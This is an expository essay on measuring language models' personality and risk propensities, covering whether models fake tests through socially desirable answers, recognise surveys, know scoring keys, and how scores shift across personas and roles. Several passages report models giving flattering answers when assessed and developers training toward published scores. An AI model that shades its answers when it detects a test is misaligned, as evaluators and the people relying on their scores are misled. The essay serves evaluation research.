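Suppose a bank chooses its investment assistant partly by published scores for risk appetite. A model that picks the prudent option in the test but recommends risky funds to clients would look safe and lose them money. Socially desirable responding means giving the answer that makes a good impression instead of the accurate one. Indirect tests are supposed to prevent it, for the following reason:

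1. To fake a test, a respondent has to know which answer looks good.
2. An indirect test hides which answer looks good.
3. Its scores therefore resist faking.

The argument works fairly well for people, who could not fake the conditional reasoning test until they learned its purpose. Both premises are doubtful for a language model. Training may have reinforced flattering answers directly, so a model could give them without working out what the test measures. If the training data included the test manuals, the model may also be able to identify the answer that looks good, however well the item disguises it.

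### More questions, more flattering answers

Researchers test for faking by changing the respondent's reasons for looking good and checking whether the answers change too. Flattering answers alone are not evidence of faking, because a respondent who claims to be considerate may be considerate.

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) varied how obvious it was that they were assessing personality. They gave models 100 Big Five statements in batches of one to 20, starting a new conversation for each batch. As batch size rose from one to 20, GPT-4's average for neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02 on a five-point scale, and its averages for the other four traits, which are more flattering, rose by 0.73 to 0.96. The average change was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores.

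GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey from only five statements more than 90% of the time. When the researchers told GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey, its answers to single statements shifted about as much as when it answered five at a time. This suggests that the answers shifted because GPT-4 recognized the survey, not just because the prompt was longer.

The shift was 0.76 points when every statement was forward-keyed and 0.37 when every statement was reverse-keyed, so a growing tendency to agree could explain part of it. That tendency would push the two figures in opposite directions, so their average, 0.57, is a rough estimate of the part due to social desirability. Rewording the statements made little difference.

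In Stanford HAI's interview with two of the researchers, *Large Language Models Just Want to Be Liked*, Johannes Eichstaedt points out that nobody trained the models to answer personality surveys this way. He suspects that they absorbed the behaviour from human writing and from training on human feedback. Faking in this sense doesn't require an intention to deceive.

These experiments date from 2023, and later results are mixed. Meyer and colleagues found midpoint scores, which a strong desirability bias would be unlikely to produce. But most of their models were small, and Salecha and colleagues found larger shifts in larger and newer models.

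*Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026) replaced self-descriptions with about 1,000 everyday situations for each of three traits: Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others), narcissism and psychopathy. Seven models chose among four actions in each situation. The researchers told the models either that their answers were private or that the results would affect a job application or a court's decision. They never told the models which answers to give.

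Most models scored lower for Machiavellianism and narcissism than in private when the job was at a psychological treatment centre, and higher when it was a leadership role that involved harming employees' interests. Describing situations therefore did not stop the models from adapting their answers. However, the study had no equally detailed prompt without stakes, so the mention of a treatment centre may have prompted kinder answers even without a reason to impress anyone.

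### When the disguise fails

Sociologists use a better disguise called a factorial survey. It describes imaginary people who differ in many ways at once and asks respondents to judge each one, for example on how likely a landlord would be to invite that person to view a flat. Respondents can't easily tell which attribute interests the researcher. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) gave four such surveys to 11 models, and each survey to roughly 500 people.

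In the landlord survey, people rated trans applicants lower than otherwise identical men, with regression coefficients of −0.21 for trans women and −0.20 for trans men. Llama 3.1 70B had similar coefficients before post-training (−0.18 and −0.21), but both rose to +0.05 afterwards. Weeber and colleagues suggest that words such as "trans" trigger favourable answers that models learned in post-training. If so, the survey hides its purpose from people but not from models.

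Post-training can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral 7B favoured trans women about equally before it (+0.17) and after it (+0.15). It is unclear whether the favourable ratings conceal a bias against the same groups. To check, Weeber and colleagues asked models questions about two people that the text didn't answer, and recorded how often they picked the stereotyped person. On this measure, where zero means no bias, Llama 3.1 70B scored 32.1 for age after post-training but only 1.4 for gender identity and 1.6 for race. There is therefore only weak evidence of hidden bias for the attributes that matter most to the argument. In a separate test, however, models wrote more toxic continuations of texts about African Americans than of texts about European Americans.

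Whether such ratings count as faked depends on what they are supposed to predict. If a landlord's software showed a model the same descriptions, the favourable ratings might predict the model's decisions well. They would be misleading only if used to predict behaviour when the description leaves the attribute implicit.

The purpose of the picture-story test may not be hidden either. Dzega and colleagues acknowledge that models may infer from the instructions that they are taking a psychological test and therefore avoid aggressive content.

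### What models know about published tests

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested how well 21 models had memorized four popular questionnaires. GPT-5 filled in an item's missing keyword correctly 79% of the time, against an average of 39% across all the models. When asked to write out an item from its number, the models produced text that was, on average, no closer in meaning to the original than a general definition of the trait. Most models had therefore only partly memorized the wording.

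The models' knowledge of the scoring was much better. They averaged 0.94 at matching items to traits, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the researchers told GPT-5 to aim for a particular score on each item, it missed by only 0.10 points on average, while random answers on a five-point scale would miss by 1.73.

Models could have this knowledge without having memorised the questionnaires. "I worry about things" is obviously about anxiety, and the study included no newly written items for comparison. A model that can work out what an item measures can fake its answer even if it has never seen the item before, which would explain why rewording the statements did not help Salecha and colleagues.

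Indirect tests may be harder to fake because their items do not name the trait they measure. An evaluator could check whether this prevents faking by giving a model conditional reasoning items and asking it to choose the answers that would make it look least aggressive. If the model could do this for newly written items, hiding the trait would offer little protection.

### Choosing between equally flattering statements

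Forced-choice questionnaires don't need to hide what they measure. They ask respondents which of two statements describes them better, such as "Get chores done right away" or "Make friends easily". If both statements are equally flattering, respondents can't make themselves look better by choosing one over the other, even if they know what the questionnaire measures.

Scoring is difficult, however. The obvious method is to count how often a respondent picks each trait's statements. Suppose a test has three pairs of statements, one for each combination of three traits, and respondents always choose the statement for whichever trait they have more of:

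| | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's true level | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben's true level | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Ana's count | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben's count | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Ana has more of every trait, but their counts are identical. Such scores, called ipsative, show which traits are strongest within one respondent but can't show which respondent has more of a trait.

Because the counts always add up to the same total, a gain on one trait requires a loss on another. With five traits whose counts vary equally, the average correlation between the counts must be −0.25, even if the traits are unrelated. *It's All Relative*, a meta-analysis of 49 samples that took matched tests in both formats, found lower correlations between traits in the forced-choice versions, although the size of the difference varied considerably.

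Thurstonian scoring, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, replaces counting with a model of each choice. It gives every statement a utility *u* = *aθ*, where *θ* is the respondent's level of the trait and *a* measures how strongly the statement reflects it. For a reverse-keyed statement, *a* is negative. If respondents answer from 1 (the left statement fits much better) to 7 (the right one does), then

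η = (u_right − u_left) / √2
P(answer ≥ k) = σ(η − κ_k)

Here σ is the logistic function from item response theory, and the thresholds κ set how large the difference in utility must be for each answer. The evaluator looks for the trait levels that best explain all of a respondent's answers.

The formula can recover absolute levels only if the pairs contain information about them. If "Get chores done right away" and "Make friends easily" both have *a* = 1, the choice depends on the difference between conscientiousness and extraversion, which is the same for Ana and Ben. Replacing the second statement with "Avoid contacts with others", which has *a* = −1, makes the choice depend on the sum of the two traits. Ana's sum is 3 and Ben's is −1, so they would answer differently.

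This new pair also has an obviously flattering answer. Pairs that reveal trait levels most clearly tend to be the easiest to fake. In matched pairs, the information about levels has to come from differences in how strongly the statements reflect their traits.

### Honest answers and good impressions

*Decoding LLM Personality Measurement* (Li, Shi and colleagues) was the first paper to compare forced choice with ordinary rating scales on language models. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) added Thurstonian scoring and paired statements of similar desirability. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the desirability of personality statements from 1 to 9, and an optimisation program selected 30 pairs whose ratings differed by at most 0.18 points. In a separate check on 100 adjectives, the two models' ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's.

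Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered as 50 invented people with known levels of the Big Five traits. For each persona, each model rated the 60 statements one at a time and also compared them in pairs, once when told to be as honest as possible and once when told to give "a really good impression".

The researchers measured faking by dividing the average shift towards the flattering end of a trait by the standard deviation of the shifts across personas. If the instruction raised agreeableness by 0.8 on average and the shifts had a standard deviation of 0.5, the effect would be 1.6. For comparison with people, they used *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field* (Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues, 2023), which pooled studies that gave people matched tests in the two formats.

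| | Single statements | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of faking, most models | Above 0.5 | At most 0.5, often near 0 |
| Effect of faking, people | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Correlation with the personas' known traits, honest answers | Often higher | At least 0.5 for most models |

With single statements, all nine models shifted in the flattering direction on all five traits. Forced choice greatly reduced this shift in most models but did not eliminate it in all of them. Forced choice also recovered the known traits somewhat less well, partly because 30 comparisons provide less information than 60 ratings.

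The human and model figures are not directly comparable. Okada and colleagues note that the human studies used varied questionnaires and did not always match statements for desirability. The effect sizes may also be in different units, because human studies often divide the shift by the standard deviation of people's scores, while the model figures use the standard deviation of the shifts. If faking raises scores by half a standard deviation, and honest and faked scores correlate at 0.9, the effect is 0.5 by the usual human measure but 0.5/√(2 × 0.1) = 1.12 by the model measure.

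The matching creates a larger problem. If we replace neuroticism with its opposite, emotional stability, so that more of every trait is flattering, each of the 30 pairs contains either two forward-keyed statements or two reverse-keyed ones. If all statements reflected their traits equally strongly, raising all five traits by the same amount would not change any answers. But the models raised all five traits when they faked the single statements. The effect is therefore small partly because the format can't register this kind of change, whether it comes from faking or from a real difference in character.

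The recovery of the known traits doesn't rule this out. Given the trait correlations the researchers used to create the personas, a test could measure the differences among a persona's five traits perfectly, miss their average level completely, and still correlate at about 0.74 with each trait. The format is therefore more trustworthy for showing which traits stand out in a model than for comparing how well behaved different models are.

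The recovery figures also come from the honest answers. Faking could distort the personas' individual scores without changing the average, for example if a model answered "about the same" to every pair. Correlating the faked answers with the known traits would test resistance more directly.

### Faking on instruction and unprompted flattery

Telling a model to make a good impression tests whether it can fake, not whether it does so without being told. Popa and colleagues found that undesirable traits increased only modestly and inconsistently when a prompt merely implied that those traits would be useful. But when the researchers told the models to project "a ruthless strategic profile", scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism rose by more than 70 percentage points in most models.

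People also fake more when told to than they do in real life. Martínez and Salgado (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*, found larger effects in experiments than among real job applicants. *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?*, which pooled data from simulated and real high-stakes settings, found that forced-choice scores rose by an average of only 0.06. Stakes can still matter outside the laboratory, though. Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, in *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings*, found that personality tests were consistently more valid in low-stakes settings than in high-stakes ones.

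Instructed faking could also understate the problem for a default assistant. If its answers are already flattering when it is told to be honest, telling it to look good can change them little. For example, a model might rate its own patience at 6.5 out of 7 when told to be honest and at 6.7 when told to impress. The shift is small, but the 6.5 may already be inflated. Okada and colleagues could check the honest answers because they knew what the personas were supposed to be like, but nobody has that information for the default assistant.

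Statements matched for general desirability can also differ in how attractive they are for a particular purpose. An applicant for an accounting job has a reason to prefer "Get chores done right away" to "Make friends easily". Speer and colleagues found that faking raised people's forced-choice scores by 0.61 on traits that suited the context, compared with 0.41 overall. A model being assessed for a job managing pension funds could choose the careful statement in each pair, even if the ambitious one would impress people just as much in other contexts.

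Finally, choosing between two equally flattering self-descriptions is still a form of self-report. Contreras found almost no relation between models' self-descriptions and human ratings of their behaviour, and removing the incentive to flatter would not by itself create one. More specific questions might help. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) notes that questions about a particular action, based on the theory of planned behaviour, predict what people do with a correlation of about 0.47. Evaluators could also have a model choose between two equally respectable pieces of advice, one careful and one ambitious, and check its score against the advice the model gives in its own words.

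### Training toward a score

If customers or regulators start using a propensity score, developers will have a reason to improve it. They could train a model on the test's published items, or similar ones, until it gives the preferred answers. They could also do this by accident, because items and scoring keys posted online can end up in training data.

Training a model toward a score is cheating only when its test answers change and its other behavior does not. A developer that wants a more cautious adviser should train it to be cautious, and a valid test should then register the change. Buchanan and Foster's experiment with retrained versions of Llama suggests that a developer can set such a score quite precisely, but it covered only portfolios.

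An evaluator can check whether a model was trained on specific items by comparing its answers on published items with its answers on unpublished ones written to the same specification. Suppose an older model, trained before publication, chooses the safe option on 55% of the published items and 57% of the unpublished ones, while a newer model chooses it on 75% and 59%. The older model's results suggest that the published items produce slightly fewer safe answers, so we would expect the newer model to choose the safe option on about 57% of them. The extra 18 percentage points are probably due to exposure to the published items. If the newer model had chosen the safe option on 75% of both sets, it might have become more cautious, or it might have learned to choose the safe option in this format.

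### Fresh items, paired designs and ordinary use

New items prevent a model from reciting memorised answers, but it may still work out what a question measures. The items also have to be reliable. Wang and colleagues made new pictures and inkblots, but the results were too unstable to show whether the new material reduced faking. The researchers then published the material online and asked that nobody train on it. An evaluator who wants to reuse items has to keep them private, which makes it harder for other researchers to check the test.

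Paired designs measure how an answer changes between two versions of a question. In the delivery van example, a model that always gives cautious estimates to look prudent would lower both estimates equally, leaving the difference unchanged. To fake the score, the model would have to change its estimates according to who benefits from each outcome. Pairing fails when a single version reveals which answer looks good, as in the landlord survey, where each description included the applicant's gender. Tests of deference have some of this weakness, because the prompt includes the user's opinion and a model may have learned that independence looks good.

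Models may also recognise that they are taking a test, whichever items or design an evaluator uses.

Measuring behaviour in ordinary use avoids much of the problem of faking. If a model recommends safe investments to real clients because it learned in training that caution looks good, the clients still get cautious advice, and the score describes that advice, whatever the model's reason for giving it.

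Ordinary use is harder to interpret, though. One model's users may be students with small savings and another's may be retired couples, so a difference in the average recommendation could come from the users. To rule this out, an evaluator could collect real requests with the users' permission and send the same ones to both models. Rare situations would still be missing, and someone would have to judge the replies. Private test items could cover the rare situations, and the evaluator could use the advice on real requests to check whether the test scores predict behavior outside the test.

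## Transfer across roles and personas

Suppose a bank tests a model's risk appetite without a persona, then deploys it with a system prompt that begins "You are a pension adviser". Even if the model answered the test without flattery, its score may not describe how it behaves as an adviser. Cho and colleagues found that one sentence in a prompt can greatly change GPT-4o's risk score. Whether a score carries over depends partly on what it is meant to describe.

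### What does the score describe?

A score could describe the network, its default assistant or another persona. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the network to an author who can write many characters, including the assistant that most users talk to.

If a model always scores 2 out of 10 for risk appetite as a pension adviser, the score describes how the network plays that character, but doesn't show that the network is cautious in other roles. A score that is stable with no persona describes the default assistant, and applies to products that leave that character mostly unchanged. A tendency describes the network itself only if it appears in every character the network plays. Testing for that takes many personas, including some very unlike the assistant.

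Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the characters a network plays explain everything it does. The network may be like a simulation engine with no aims of its own, or it may play the assistant for reasons unrelated to the assistant's character. Persona tests can't easily settle this, because both views predict the same answers as long as the network keeps playing the assistant.

They also review experiments in which models trained to write insecure code began to express a wish to harm people. They explain that training on an answer makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. If so, the version of Llama that Buchanan and Foster trained to be almost indifferent to portfolio risk should also give bolder career advice.

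### Scores, rankings and patterns

Three imaginary models take a test of risk appetite, scored from 0 to 10, in three roles:

| | Pension adviser | No persona | Start-up coach | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Model B | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Model C | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

None of the models keeps the same score across roles. But Model B scores one point above Model A in every role, so their ranking transfers. A bank that tested both with no persona would correctly pick A as the more cautious pension adviser. Models A and C have the same average score and the same score with no persona, but C is much bolder than A as a pension adviser and much more cautious as a coach.

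Statisticians describe this by splitting each score into parts:

score = overall average + model effect + role effect + interaction

For A and B, the overall average is 4.5. Model A's effect is −0.5 and the pension adviser's is −2, which adds up to A's score of 2 and leaves no interaction. For A and C, the overall average is 4 and the model and role effects are all zero. An interaction of −2 therefore has to explain A's score as a pension adviser, and one of +2 has to explain C's. Averaging the square of each part over the six scores gives its variance:

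| Models compared | Model | Role | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.25 | 2.67 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0 | 2.67 |

A ranking transfers when the model variance is large compared with the interaction. Role variance doesn't affect rankings, because it shifts every model's score by the same amount, but it can change which models pass a fixed limit. If the bank rejected any model that scored above 4 with no persona, it would reject Model B, which scores only 3 in the role the bank needs.

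*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies this approach, called generalizability theory, to language models that grade language learners' replies. For a test of models across a sample of roles, and ignoring noise between runs, the reliability of the ranking is

model variance / (model variance + interaction variance / number of roles)

If the model variance is 1 and the interaction variance is 2, testing in one role gives a reliability of 0.33, and averaging over six roles gives 0.75. If the evaluator needs the level of the score as well as the ranking, role variance also counts as error. A role variance of 4 then lowers the six-role reliability to 1/(1 + 2/6 + 4/6) = 0.50. Repeating the test in a single role does not raise either figure, because agreement between runs is evidence only about that prompt. A bank that will use the model only as a pension adviser can test that role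 alone, and the interaction is then part of what it wants to measure.

### If-then patterns

An interaction may be noise, or it may be characteristic of the model. Psychologists usually averaged people's behaviour over situations, as with the honesty tests for schoolchildren, and treated the remaining variation as error. In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, Mischel and Shoda (1995) argued that this variation can be characteristic of a person, because people also have stable patterns of the form "if A, she does X, but if B, she does Y".

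Their main evidence came from a six-week summer camp for children aged 7 to 13. Researchers observed each child for an average of 167 hours and recorded behaviour in five situations, such as when a peer teased them or an adult praised them. They compared each child with the average for that situation, which removes the situation's average effect, the equivalent of the role effect. One child was much more verbally aggressive than others when an adult gave a warning, but less so when a peer approached in a friendly way. Another child was most aggressive when peers were friendly.

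The researchers then correlated each child's profile over one set of encounters with the same child's profile over another set. If the differences between situations were only noise, these correlations would average zero. They averaged 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly or helpful talk. The patterns were real but modest, and they left much of the variation unexplained.

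Model C could have such a pattern. It might counter the habit it associates with each role, urging pensioners to take more risk and founders to take less. If so, it would also be bold as an insurance adviser, which its average score of 4 would not predict. An evaluator would need new items and new role descriptions to test this. Rerunning the same prompts would be too easy a test because many models give nearly the same answers each time, whereas the children faced different encounters.

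The evaluator would also have to find out which features of a role affect behaviour. Mischel and Shoda drew their situations from children's and staff's descriptions of one another, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". For risk appetite, who bears the loss might predict behaviour in new roles better than job titles would.

### Characters within one model

*Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure stability across contexts. Twenty-one models, all now long out of date, played 60 characters from Tolkien's books or 50 real people. Each character chatted about a topic such as chess and then answered a questionnaire about values. The paper mostly ranked characters played by the same model, rather than ranking different models, and checked whether the order held across contexts. For example, if Gandalf valued tradition more than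 another character did after talking about chess, he should still do so after telling a joke.

The most stable model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, had an average correlation between topics of 0.43 for the fictional characters and 0.50 for the real people. For comparison, studies of humans found correlations of 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12, and 0.66 between 20 and 28. People's values should change more over several years of growing up than a character's values do during a chat about chess.

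Mixtral's correlation for the fictional characters fell from 0.42 to 0.15 as conversations grew from 3 messages to 43, but the order of values within each character, such as benevolence above power, remained stable. Kovač and colleagues found that the characters were drifting towards the same profile, which explains both results. A stable profile can therefore be a sign that the model is no longer expressing the persona.

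Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, tested whether personas stay consistent across tasks. Five open models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters played personas defined by happiness, occupation, personality or political stance. They answered surveys, wrote essays and social media posts, and took part in single-turn and multi-turn chats. GPT-4o labelled the written responses, and its chance-corrected agreement with human labels was 0.68.

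The researchers measured inconsistency by entropy. If a share *p* of the responses gets one of two labels, it is

H = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The score is 0 when all responses get the same label and 1 when they are split evenly among the labels. A persona that comes across as happy in nine responses out of ten scores 0.47. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.07 for happiness, 0.23 for occupation, 0.27 for personality and 0.40 for political stance.

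Models were most consistent in surveys, essays and posts. In chats, traits the prompt assigned were not significantly more consistent than traits it left out. This result may overstate how much personas fade in conversation, because neutral responses counted as inconsistent, and a right-wing character has little reason to mention politics when asked about music. Still, a persona may be much less noticeable in a chat than a survey would suggest.

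Assigning a persona one trait also changed others. In the detailed results for Qwen 2.5 32B, economist personas came across as introverted and those with the other occupations as extraverted, while sad personas were less conscientious than happy ones. An evaluator who tells a model to answer as an economist may therefore change its willingness to take risks by triggering a stereotype about economists.

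### Changed places and life events

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PTCBENCH*, changed a model's circumstances instead of its character. They gave a Big Five questionnaire to four models and two agent frameworks, first with no situation and then with each of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, and six life events, such as marriage or unemployment. Some of the shifts across the 39,240 records were large. In the divorce condition, GPT-4o mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism rose by 11.6, where each trait has a maximum score of 60.

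The prompt largely called for such changes. It included the model's earlier scores and instructions to "immerse yourself fully in this situation" and retake the test. A model that follows these instructions should answer as a recently divorced person might. The study therefore shows how models play a recently divorced person, but not whether their advice would change if a user mentioned a divorce in passing.

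The paper's text also conflicts with its detailed table. The text reports increases of up to 10 points in Gemini 2.0 Flash's openness and extraversion in certain places, but the table gives effects slightly below zero for both traits in all six places. The claim that models change far more than people do relies on the same estimates, so it needs confirmation. The reliability figures are partly a result of selection, because the researchers reran any assessment whose averaged reliability did not exceed 0.8. Even so, single-run reliability fell in all five systems with published figures when the prompt included a situation, for example from 0.96 to 0.86 for Gemini.

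In this study, AutoGen, a framework for running models as agents, used GPT-4o mini. Its conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points in several places, while the score for GPT-4o mini on its own typically fell by about 2. If these figures are right, the software around the model affected the score more than the place did, and a score for GPT-4o mini would not transfer to an agent built on it.

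### Agreeable personas and agreement with users

*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) studied whether models agree more with users when playing more agreeable characters. Thirteen open models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, played 275 personas ranging from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Each model first rated every persona's agreeableness on 40 statements. It then responded in character to 4,950 prompts in which a user stated an opinion and invited agreement. A response scored 1 for agreeing, 0.5 for partly agreeing and 0 for disagreeing.

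In nine of the models, the more agreeable personas agreed with users more often, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.87. In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model, the correlation was −0.48. In the same nine models, the average persona agreed less often than the model did with no persona. A test of the default assistant would therefore have overestimated how often most of these characters agree.

The published averages also make it possible to check whether the ranking of models transfers. These are five of the 13:

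| Model | No persona | Average of 275 personas |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Yi 6B | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.76, so the ranking mostly transfers even though the scores don't. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 1B are exceptions. They score almost the same without a persona, but Llama's personas agree less than those of nearly every other model and Gemma's agree more.

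Some of the drop in agreement may come from the scoring, which relied on keywords and text patterns. A gruff character can agree without using the expected words.

### Does an item mean the same thing in another role?

Comparing scores across roles assumes that the items work the same way in each role, a property called *measurement invariance*. In the statement "I would accept a 10% chance of failure to get a better result", failure might mean rewriting a report for the default assistant, but a patient's death for a model playing a surgeon. The model could reject the statement as a surgeon without having become more averse to risk.

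A simple model of an answer *x* shows how this distorts the score:

x = τ + λθ + ε

Here θ is the trait, λ is how strongly the answer reflects it, τ is the answer expected when the trait is zero, and ε is noise. Suppose the trait is risk appetite, and λ is 0.5 in both roles, but τ is 1 for the default assistant and 0 for the surgeon. A model with a risk appetite of 6 answers 4 by default and 3 as a surgeon. An evaluator who applies the default formula to the surgeon's answer gets (3 − 1)/0.5 = 4, and wrongly concludes that risk appetite has fallen by two points.

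*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) describes a weaker condition, metric invariance, which requires only λ to be the same. An evaluator could then compare differences between models within each role, but not one model's level in two roles. If every model playing a surgeon gave the officially approved answer, λ would drop to zero and the item could not rank models in that role.

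*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj et al., 2026) provides evidence that the meaning of items changes. Fifty models answered 45 questionnaires in three ways: with no stated identity, as a typical human, and as themselves, using rough equivalents of human experiences. Answering as a typical human reduced the variance between models by about 61%. Some reduction is unsurprising because all the models were describing the same kind of person.

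But the reduction in variance was much larger for some items than others. For "I can close my eyes and easily picture a scene", the variance was 13.5 times as large with no stated identity as under the human instruction. With no identity, the item may partly measure whether a model claims to have an inner life, while under the human instruction it measures the model's assumptions about people. When such items were given the most weight in the score, the ranking of models with no identity correlated at only 0.48 with their ranking when they answered as themselves. The choice between giving no identity and asking models to answer as themselves therefore matters, since either could pass for a test of the default assistant.

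*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) objects that invariance is a poor standard for simulated personas because it is hard to achieve even between groups of people. This is a fair objection to using invariance to measure how realistic a persona is, but anyone comparing a surgeon persona's score with the default assistant's still needs the items to be comparable. Stating the stakes helps because the meaning of "a 10% chance of losing $1,000 of the client's money" depends less on the role than the meaning of "a 10% chance of failure" does.

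### Disposition or skill at following a description?

*Measure what Matters* (Yost, Jain et al., 2025) combined situational judgement tests with unusually detailed personas. Experts wrote 20 scenarios from police work, and a language model produced variations on them. Each scenario has six plausible responses, one for each trait in HEXACO, a personality model that resembles the Big Five but adds a trait called honesty-humility. GPT-4.1 wrote personas of police officers based on demographic data, summaries of police memoirs and archetypes such as the "Tough Cop".

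Yost and colleagues analysed four million responses, focusing on Gemma 3 4B, a small model. They report that the personas behaved consistently across repeated runs, and that trait scores correlated with results on separate benchmarks of truthfulness and emotional understanding. They interpret the traits as stable behavioural tendencies.

The benchmark results suggest that a persona affects behavior beyond the police scenarios. But a model that infers from a description what a tough officer would do will also behave consistently across runs. That consistency may come from the description, in which case another model that interprets it equally well would show the same "trait".

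*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a model one real person's answers to a questionnaire and asks it to complete six other questionnaires as that person. It repeats this for 272 people. A model that did this well would produce 272 coherent personalities that were not its own.

The same doubt applies when there is no persona. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), models gave similar scores to questionnaire items about the same construct, but the probabilities of the responses they would generate did not group by construct. The models may have answered consistently because they recognised which items were about the same construct.

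Skill also explains part of the result on agreeableness, since a model can hardly act out differences that it doesn't detect. Three of the four models without a positive correlation rated all the personas about equally agreeable, with standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Eight of the nine models with a positive correlation had standard deviations of at least 0.16. The fourth model without a positive correlation, GPT-OSS 20B, distinguished the personas well but still agreed less when playing agreeable ones.

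An evaluator can separate a model's skill at playing characters from its disposition by checking whether its errors tend to go in the same direction. Suppose two models each play 20 characters whose descriptions specify a risk appetite from 2 to 8. Model D almost always behaves about one point more boldly than the description. Model E misses by two points, sometimes too bold and sometimes too cautious. Model E is worse at following descriptions. Model D follows them closely but leans towards risk whichever character it plays, which is evidence of a disposition that belongs to the network or carries over from the default assistant.

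Reusens and colleagues found a tendency of this kind. The models they tested had trouble staying antagonistic or careless while playing a character, but could be consistently sad or neurotic. Poor role-playing in general would not explain why some unpleasant traits were so much harder to sustain than others.

Another option is to leave risk out of the descriptions. If Model D's surgeons, teachers and pilots all take more risks than Model E's, the descriptions can't explain the difference. The two models might stereotype one profession differently, but their stereotypes probably don't differ in the same direction for all three. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) cautions that a persona that looks right on a questionnaire may not last through a long interaction, so the evaluator should also test late in a conversation.

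Personas can also affect capability. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) induced high and low levels of each Big Five trait by changing the activity of particular neurons in four models with 7 billion to 9 billion parameters. All ten changes lowered average accuracy on a multi-step reasoning test, and low extraversion lowered it by 39.5 percentage points. All ten raised accuracy on an instruction-following test. Since high and low levels of the same trait changed accuracy in the same direction, the intervention itself, rather than the trait, probably caused much of the effect. Prompted personas may reduce accuracy less, but a persona that seems bolder could simply be worse at arithmetic. Evaluators should therefore repeat their competence checks in every role.

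### What a test report should state

Anyone who publishes a propensity score should include the full system prompt and the exact wording of the questions. Readers need to know whether the prompt asked the model to answer as itself, as a typical person or as a character, and how long the conversation had lasted. If the model ran inside an agent framework or another product, they also need that product's name and settings.

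The report should give the scores for each role separately, along with the number of runs and the results of the competence checks. With enough models and roles, it can also give the variance due to model, role, their interaction and noise. It should specify whether the evidence supports a stable score, ranking or pattern, because a reader who sees only an average can't tell Model A from Model C.

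A report should state a range of use no wider than the conditions it tested. It might say: "Model A scored 2 as a pension adviser, 4 with no persona and 6 as a start-up coach, in conversations of up to five messages. It scored one point below Model B in each role. We did not test it as an agent." A bank could use this to choose between A and B as a pension adviser that answers short questions. The bank would need another test before letting either model move clients' money.
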